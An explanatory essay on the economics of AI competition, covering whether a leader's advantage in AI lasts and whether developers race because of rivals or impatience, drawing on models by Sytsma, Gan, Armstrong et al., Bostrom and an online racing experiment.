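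This loop does not need AI that improves itself. If better AI also speeds up AI research, but only in the leading economy, the quality gap may grow by itself instead of decaying. If it does, the decay rate a is negative and the inequality always holds.

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy AI more widely than its chips allow, and the loop runs through money instead. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use and more learning. If m measures how strongly an income lead speeds up hardware investment, and h is the rate at which a hardware lead decays, the gaps widen when

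w × m > a × (h − m)

With w at 0.5, a at 0.15 and h at 0.2, m must exceed about 0.046, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 4.6% of national income a year on AI hardware. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud computing infrastructure in late 2025 at about 0.4% of world output, so in this example the money loop would need a share roughly eleven times as large.

Sytsma calls a lead that reinforces itself a decisive economic advantage, as distinct from a head start, which is only temporary. A small head start can become decisive if the feedback loops are strong enough, and a large one fades if they are weak.

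*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives a similar condition for competing firms. In its model, a market moves towards monopoly once user data improve a firm's AI fast enough relative to how quickly the data go out of date. Early models learned mostly from public text, which gave no firm an advantage. Developers now also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers and on AI-generated text, and the paper argues that this pushes the industry past the threshold. The argument is theoretical and, as with search engines, depends on how quickly extra data stop helping.

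### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the values of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times and followed each pair of economies for 20 years. The leader had a head start of between 3 and 24 months. In half of the runs, investment responded quickly to higher productivity, with these results:

| Head start | Gap closes in the end | Gap widens, but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
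|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

About a fifth of the runs converged whatever the head start, so a longer head start affects how far the gap widens much more than whether it widens. When investment responded slowly, about the same share of runs converged, but fewer of the others reached a hundredfold gap. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

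Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, only 82, or about 4%, did so without self-improving AI. The money loop was responsible for all but two of those. According to Sytsma's essay, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

Sytsma drew each rate evenly between two limits, and these percentages depend largely on those limits, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which the quality gap feeds itself ranged from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so about five draws in eight assumed a self-improving lead, which always diverges in this model. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 others, more than half of which converged. Extreme outcomes would therefore be far less common than the table suggests if self-improving leads are unlikely, and more common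 if they are certain.

The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess that rests on three other guesses. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would raise the quality of AI in the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after rivals had copied the rest. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and the share of draws with a self-improving lead would fall from five in eight to two in five.

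The ranges for w and u run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says that no past experience helps to set them. They allow values that are large compared with the decay rates. Even when the quality gap decays by itself, w × u exceeds a × b in about six draws out of seven. Most of the runs that converged must therefore have done so because hardware was scarce, not because rivals copied quickly.

The model also keeps every rate constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a large size. The model includes only two economies, with no allies or third countries, and their AI always works reliably.

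Once the leader was five times richer in the model, Sytsma let the follower slow the leader's research and hardware production. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of the cases with it. How long a lead lasts therefore depends mainly on whether AI speeds up AI research within one economy, while copying and trade spread the gains between economies.

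### How often the leader changes

The model compares economies. Between firms, leads may decay faster, because engineers change jobs and customers can change suppliers.

In early evidence on firms, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra counted 14 companies that had built models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and over the same period it cut the cost of generating text by 92%. Some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra nevertheless warned that the market could tip towards one or a few firms, because training costs were rising and users get used to one system. They also described "intelligence feedback loops", in which the winner uses its AI to build the next generation sooner.

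Leads have since become shorter. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

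A laboratory's new model can also take the record from its previous one. Globaia counts 12 occasions since GPT-4 on which the record passed from one laboratory to another, so at least five of the 17 changes were probably of this kind. Each model would also spend less time at the top if laboratories released smaller improvements more often, even with no change in their relative positions.

The lead has also passed only among a small group of laboratories. Epoch AI finds that every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. The leading laboratories may therefore be unable to keep a lead over each other, yet still stay ahead of everyone else. To see whether everyone else is catching up, researchers compare the best models with those of two overlapping groups, Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

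### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how long a follower takes to match a score after the leader reaches it. Britain's AI Safety Institute compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The American standards institute NIST tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Inc. Russia. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

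| Follower | Tests | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, 2025 | Broad index | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Broad index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
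| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Broad index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | NIST's tests | about 8 | NIST |

A lag of three to ten months is short compared with the leads that pioneers have held in most product markets, but it has lasted for years. The gap on private benchmarks is probably a better guide than the gap on public ones, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The four-month figure may also be too low. It corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI calculates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

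Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether Chinese developers are catching up. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models scored 3% below their American rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). On the test it used, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* uses a different index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The article predicts that the Chinese lag will grow to as much as nine months.

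The two results could both be right, because strong models score close together on an easy test and further apart on a hard one. If the first test is scored out of 100, DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6. DeepSeek's model therefore missed about 14% more points, a larger gap than the 3% difference in scores suggests. The comparisons also include different models, and the second index's method had recently changed.

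Followers have caught up with far less computing power than the leaders used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in China six months later, took roughly 1% as many (about 6 × 10²⁴) and scored slightly higher on the index. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

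Part of that saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a leader's stronger model. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Distillation can narrow a gap quickly, but once the follower's model matches the leader's, it has nothing left to copy. This would explain why followers keep coming close to the lead without taking it.

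Leaders can also influence how fast their leads shrink. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States has also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese firms, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips.

### Whether customers stay

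A follower that matches the leader's model still has to win its customers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests this is fairly easy. It studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. Apps there commonly used several models at once, and new models gained users quickly before settling at a steady level within weeks. Some new models mainly took customers from competitors, while others mainly brought in new demand. As with credit cards, using several at once weakens the pull towards one winner. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch, so its data probably overstate how freely a company with one large contract would switch.

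Prices, however, suggest that a lead can last. Many customers still pay several times as much for closed models as for open-weight ones, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes this as a sign of substantial switching costs. But customers may equally be paying for things that don't come with a downloaded model. The paper notes that they also buy tools, reliable capacity and a supplier they can hold to a contract. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether new customers, who have nothing to switch from, pay the same premium.

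Followers do not necessarily stay cheap either. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched the leading models and charged accordingly. The paper finds no clear saving over its rivals after allowing for its speed and the amount of text it generates. The two releases fit a market in which a follower cuts prices while it is behind and raises them when it catches up.

How concentrated the AI market is depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, uses a standard index of concentration that adds up the squares of competitors' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index was about 490 for organisations' shares of the frontier models released in 2025, roughly what 20 developers of equal size would score. For countries' shares, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all such models now come from the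 United States or China. Three cloud computing companies hold 63% of their market, so the supply of computing power can be concentrated even when many organisations develop models.

Release counts don't measure sales. A developer that releases ten little-used models counts for more than a developer that releases one popular model. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample and American organisations released 68, but no Chinese model led Epoch AI's index.

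Revenue figures show Anthropic, a follower, overtaking OpenAI, which had the first popular chatbot. In early 2026, Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At such rates, a firm with a tenth of its rival's revenue catches up in a little over two years. This is evidence against the idea that being first had locked in OpenAI's customers.

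Todd also notes that revenue pays for computing power. The money loop therefore exists, but it does not favor a developer for entering first. It is also weaker than in Sytsma's model, because a developer can spend more than it earns. As long as investors expect large profits later, they will pay for a follower's chips as well as a leader's. The loop would strengthen if investors lost patience and developers had to fund themselves from sales. In China, where more than 1,100 language models compete, Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry may make no profit until 2030 and the price war may prevent any firm from gaining an edge.

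The shortage of computing power has so far helped keep the market open. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, but demand for AI output still seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI. A leader that cannot serve every customer leaves some for its rivals. But the shortage would favour a leader that secured most of the new chips.

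### When AI does the research

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra forecast "intelligence feedback loops." In November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, the independent evaluator METR reported that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

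Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and they think it helps them far more than METR estimates. Those using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this overstates the real gain. If individual gains are close to that large, something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, must be limiting the company's overall progress to a doubling.

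Faster progress at one laboratory does not lengthen its lead in months if its followers speed up equally, but it does widen the gap in capability. If every laboratory doubles its speed from 14 to 28 index points a year, a four-month lead grows from 4.7 points to 9.3. How much this matters depends on whether customers, or governments, care about months or capability.

Whether the lead also grows in months depends on how improvements spread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares how strongly each improvement speeds up the next with how much harder further progress becomes. Improvements amplify each other when this number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. The paper finds that when laboratories share improvements, the whole field can amplify itself even if no single laboratory could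 do so alone.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, learn from each other through publications, former employees or distillation. As a result, each one's gain in a development cycle equals 0.8 times its own previous gain plus 0.4 times its rival's. In the first cycle, A gains 15 points and B gains 5.

| Cycle | A's gain | B's gain | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
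| 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 16.2 |

Their combined progress grows by a fifth every cycle, but A's lead never exceeds about 16.7 points. Either laboratory alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. In this example, a lead grows without limit only if the weight on a laboratory's own gains exceeds the weight on its rival's by at least 1, as with 1.3 and 0.2. So for a lead to last, AI must speed up AI research and the leader must keep most of the benefit.

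Leaders have begun to protect that benefit. METR's published report omits most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it as confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals don't yet know its methods but could use them.

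Keeping a model private also stops rivals from distilling it. METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Public rankings leave out private models, so the leader's true lead may be longer than the published figures suggest. However, rivals also have internal models, so their true positions are hidden too. A private model can speed up the research loop, but it earns no revenue and collects no data from customers, which can weaken the loops that depend on them.

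The research loop may also run into shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The loop stops sustaining itself if any of these inputs is both indispensable and scarce. More capable AI can then raise output and pay for the missing chips or data through the money loop. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

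If chips became the bottleneck, the laboratory with the most chips would have the advantage, and copying its methods would help a rival less. Secrecy would matter more if ideas were the bottleneck. METR's study covers only one company, so it cannot show which is more likely. A comparison of how much several laboratories have accelerated, including at least one follower, would be much better evidence of whether leads will last.

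### What tipping would look like

Evidence that a market is tipping has to show a self-reinforcing shift toward one leader, not just a large lead. By February 2024, GPT-4 had led for about a year, longer than any model since, but it then lost first place and a long series of short-lived leaders followed. An observer in February 2024 could easily have mistaken its lead for a lasting advantage.

A leader's share of new customers is better evidence of whether its lead will last than its share of all customers. Suppose a developer serves 40% of customers and attracts 60% of newcomers. If it keeps attracting 60%, its total share will rise towards 60% and level off. If it attracts 70% of newcomers once it serves half of the market, and 80% once it serves 60%, the lead itself may be attracting customers, though researchers would also have to rule out that its product was simply getting better.

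Frequent changes in which company leads offer a way around that problem. Each time a rival releases a better model, some customers switch. Researchers could measure how many switch for a given difference in quality, and whether that number falls from one release to the next. If it does, customers are becoming harder to win, even if the lead keeps changing. Fradkin's data could support this test for apps on OpenRouter, but large companies' contracts would be more informative.

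Prices would add to the evidence. If a developer raised its price without improving its product, and kept both its old customers and its share of new ones, it would have real power over the market. Being able to raise prices only for old customers would be evidence of switching costs alone.

The clearest sign of the research loop would be a leader pulling away from rivals that were also using AI in their research. The gap would need to grow in months as well as in points, on private tests and with unreleased models included. If the rivals weren't using AI this way, a growing gap might only mean that they had been slow to adopt the tools. The warning would be stronger if the leader's costs of progress were falling faster than its followers' and investors were withdrawing from the followers, because both would make the gap harder to close.

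## Do AI developers hurry because of rivals or because of impatience?

AI developers are moving fast whether or not a lead lasts, but their speed alone is not enough to tell whether they fear coming second or want the reward soon. Most economists who have modelled the AI race have focused on developers' rank.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

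A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

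s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With µ = 1, dropping every precaution adds as much to a team's score as the whole range of capability, and the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

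More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities does too. When capabilities are public, the best team knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead of the second best, and it gives up most when the two are close. A visible lead could end the step-by-step patent races, but in this model a close rival can still win by dropping its precautions.

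An extra team can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

In the model, teams do not discount the future and gain nothing by finishing sooner, except when it puts them ahead of a rival. A team without rivals would choose full safety, so all the danger comes from competition to finish first. This shows that rivalry is enough to make teams careless, but not that it explains how real laboratories behave.

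### Racing for a bad bet

Firms in Armstrong and colleagues' model give up safety directly. Real firms have limited staff and computing power, and whatever they use for speed they cannot use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

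When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise pays 100 to the firm that builds it. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 20, so it would not build AGI. If a rival will build it anyway, with the same danger, a firm that stays out expects to lose 80. A firm that joins and wins half the time expects to lose only 50. The catastrophe costs the firm the same either way, as when one firm's unsafe product closes a whole market, so its decision depends only on its chance of winning the prize. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

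*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It cites the closing of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence, and attributes the closures to fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. But a laboratory might also close a safety team because it was impatient or thought the danger was small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the incentive more cautiously, noting that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors.

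### What would persuade a laboratory to wait a month?

Gan's model of three competing laboratories includes both rivalry and discounting, so it can be used to compare their effects. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's stake.

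The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and an earlier finish improves a laboratory's odds without guaranteeing a win. Against any one rival,

odds of winning = e^(κ × months ahead)

where κ measures how decisive a head start is. If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery, and if κ is very large, the first to finish always wins. Gan uses 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year's lead makes them 2.5 to 1. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third.

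Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the industry's cumulative hazard before a laboratory would accept the delay. He calls this reduction the hurdle and calculates it in three steps.

1. Finishing a month later costs a laboratory 0.25% of its stake through discounting, because Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year.
2. It also lowers the laboratory's chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Half of its stake is the expected prize and the other half is business it keeps whoever wins, so this costs another 2.5%.
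3. Together these make 2.75%. But a laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger. The industry's hazard would have to fall by three times as much, 8.25%, for each month that all three waited before any one of them would choose to wait.

Gan rounds this to 8.3% and splits it into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the danger each laboratory shifts onto its rivals, and 7.5 for the contest. If a rule delayed all three laboratories together, their odds of winning would not change and they would count the whole danger, so the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

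### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Dividing the hurdle this way overstates the contest's role by making it look responsible for almost everything. The 7.5 is 2.5 multiplied by three, because the shifted danger makes every private reason for speed count three times as much. The two forces strengthen each other, which becomes clear when either is removed.

| What drives the laboratories besides discounting | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
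|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shifted danger | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shifted danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from putting Gan's 3.1% into his formula for arrival dates. Shares this small are still enough to finish within a few years because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months.

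A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest between laboratories first achieves 63 of those points, or 91%. If the laboratories first have to count all the danger that their own research adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total fall. Gan averages the results of the two orders and attributes about 65% of the fall to the contest. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could confirm it, because there is no answer to which force came first.

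The number of rivals also matters. Two laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four would take about 15 months, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra one need not make the others work faster, but the total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

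### What the model assumes

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chose the strength of the contest, κ, to produce that result rather than measuring it. The 2.5 to 1 odds therefore account for the part of the assumed speed that discounting and shifted danger do not explain. If laboratories have some other reason to hurry, its effect is included in the strength of the contest.

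The results depend most on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a hurdle of only 1.7% explains the same speed. The contest then accounts for 69% or 20% of the extra danger, depending on whether it or impatience is removed first, and 44% on average.

If the danger is below about 12%, the model predicts that laboratories will hurry even without a contest. At 10%, a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that three laboratories would want in return for waiting because of discounting and shifted danger alone. By the same arithmetic, even a laboratory with no rivals would spend at least half its computing power on research if the danger was below about 4%.

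Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%. He argues that these figures should be lower than the one in his model because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. But a laboratory's speed depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders who put the chance at one in ten may hurry because waiting seems to add little safety, even if they are patient and indifferent to the prize.

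The model also leaves out what the laboratories earn from customers during the takeoff period. A laboratory that needs a better AI system to cover its costs has a reason to hurry that does not depend on finishing first.

### Could impatience explain the same speed?

This section's calculation uses Gan's model of technology and danger but makes the laboratories more impatient than he does. Without a contest for rank, the hurdle for three racing laboratories is three times their monthly discount rate, so a rate of 2.75% a month gives the same 8.25% as in Gan's model. Impatient laboratories that did not care about rank would therefore race exactly as fast as his patient ones.

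In each row below, three competing laboratories take 18 months and run a 75% risk, but the pace they would choose together differs. The middle row interpolates between Gan's results.

| Discount rate per month | Contest's part of the 8.25% hurdle | Period the laboratories would choose together | Chance of catastrophe at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7.5 | 69 months | 6% |
| 1% | 5.25 | about 51 months | about 15% |
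| 2.75% | 0 | 37 months | 33% |

Rivalry for a prize makes AI laboratories move faster than they would if they chose a pace together. It doesn't change the pace they would choose together, because one of them wins the prize either way. Impatience raises both the pace they choose separately and the pace they would choose together. Laboratories driven only by impatience would still welcome a common rule, because each exposes the others to danger, but they would agree to a much shorter delay than laboratories driven only by rivalry.

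A discount rate of 2.75% a month is about 39% a year, eleven times the rate Gan assumes. That seems too high for an established company. But a patient laboratory that saw a 2.5% chance each month of losing its funding would behave the same way, because that risk adds to its discount rate. The joint pace can therefore show whether laboratories care about when they finish or about their place in the race, but not why they care about when they finish.

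Hyperbolic discounting can produce the same rate. If k is about 0.055 a month, a reward 18 months away is worth about half its full value, and the discount rate at that point is 2.8% a month. Laboratories that discount this way would initially agree to a period of about 45 months, but with six months left their discount rate would rise to about 4% a month and they would want to finish sooner than planned. Laboratories with a constant rate would keep to their timetable. If an industry agreed on a pace and later asked to speed up, without learning anything new about the danger or about outsiders, that would be evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

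Present bias cannot explain the speed in this model, because the whole reward arrives at the end of the period and β cancels.

Real races probably involve both rivalry and impatience. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can pause or race. In the model, the point at which tied firms switch from pausing to racing depends on both their discount rate and their rivalry.

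Public statements about a common pace have so far done little to show whether developers hurry because of rivals or impatience. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom", but added that after the slowdown "progress will still seem fast". Impatient laboratories would choose a modest slowdown, but so would patient ones that expected developers abroad to ignore the rule.

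### Lives that depend on the date

Some people want powerful AI soon for reasons that are neither commercial nor competitive. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about five million for each month of delay. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

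Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and successfully launching superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by cutting their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, they should accept up to a 97% chance that the launch kills everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, they should accept at most a one-in-three chance. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Caution would be much more valuable if he also counted future generations, who would never exist after a catastrophe.

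Waiting becomes more attractive when safety research lowers the risk over time. In that case, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and that no delay is best if the risk is already low. He recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers can make a system safe faster once they have it to work on.

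In this setting, impatience can be a reason to wait. The extra centuries of life that a successful launch could bring lie mostly in the distant future, so people who discount the future value those years less, while a failed launch would kill them soon. In Bostrom's simplest model, discounting therefore makes the best launch date later. It makes the date earlier only if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

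Bostrom's figures can also be compared with Gan's hurdles, although neither author does this. People with an average of 40 years left have about a 0.2% chance of dying in any month. A month's delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts the hazard of catastrophe by more than about 0.2%, which is close to Gan's 0.25% for a common rule. Even if they discount at 3% a year and life after the launch would be vastly better, the figure rises only to about 0.5%. Someone who expects to live another ten years would need a reduction of about 0.8%.

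All of these are far below the 8.25% that explains an 18-month race. With Gan's technology and his 75% danger, concern for the lives of existing people would justify a takeoff period of five or six years. It could justify racing only if the danger were much smaller.

### What laboratories do when a rival moves

A laboratory that cares only about how soon the technology arrives has no reason to change its plans when a competitor gets ahead. A laboratory's response to a rival's success is therefore better evidence of its motives than its usual speed.

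The preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved resources from planned products to the response. This looks like a concern for rank, though a laboratory can also learn from a rival's success that faster progress is possible.

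In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other laboratories continued. Qi sees both episodes as the result of a race with a strong first-mover advantage. But Kaplan's reason concerns the danger, not the prize for being first, and it would apply even if coming second had no disadvantage. A laboratory in Gan's model gains little safety by slowing down alone for the same reason. Companies also have an interest in blaming their rivals, so their explanations are weaker evidence than their actions.

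In Qi's own model of when to release a system, a firm with no rival behaves like the scientist with a maturing idea. With the same growth rates and 5% discount rate, it also waits about three years. If two firms compete and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after about ten months. Perfectly patient rivals would wait only about three months longer, so in this example even a moderate first-mover advantage shortens the wait far more than impatience does.

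### Rivals in an online experiment

Experimenters can remove the effect of impatience by paying everyone at the same time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each pair of participants played two companies developing a technology. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

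Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These are the average earnings under those rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

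| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always safe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction was right. The 10% group, which was added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often.

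The earnings may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a safe rival, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize at little risk, whatever the maximum is. A higher maximum makes the outcome much worse when both sides are unsafe throughout, but hardly reduces the temptation to get half a step ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found in one analysis that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. But two people in a pair may make similar choices without copying each other. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller. Among participants who had just made a safe choice themselves, the odds were about 1.3 times as high if the rival had made an unsafe one, and this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

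The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safe development, each step a participant was behind was associated with higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern was slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn that they do not show causation.

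Participants in the experiment played for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Unsafe choices paid more in each round even without the prize, so some people might have made them with nobody to beat. The experiment cannot show how many, because Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival.

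## What would make racing AI developers slow down?

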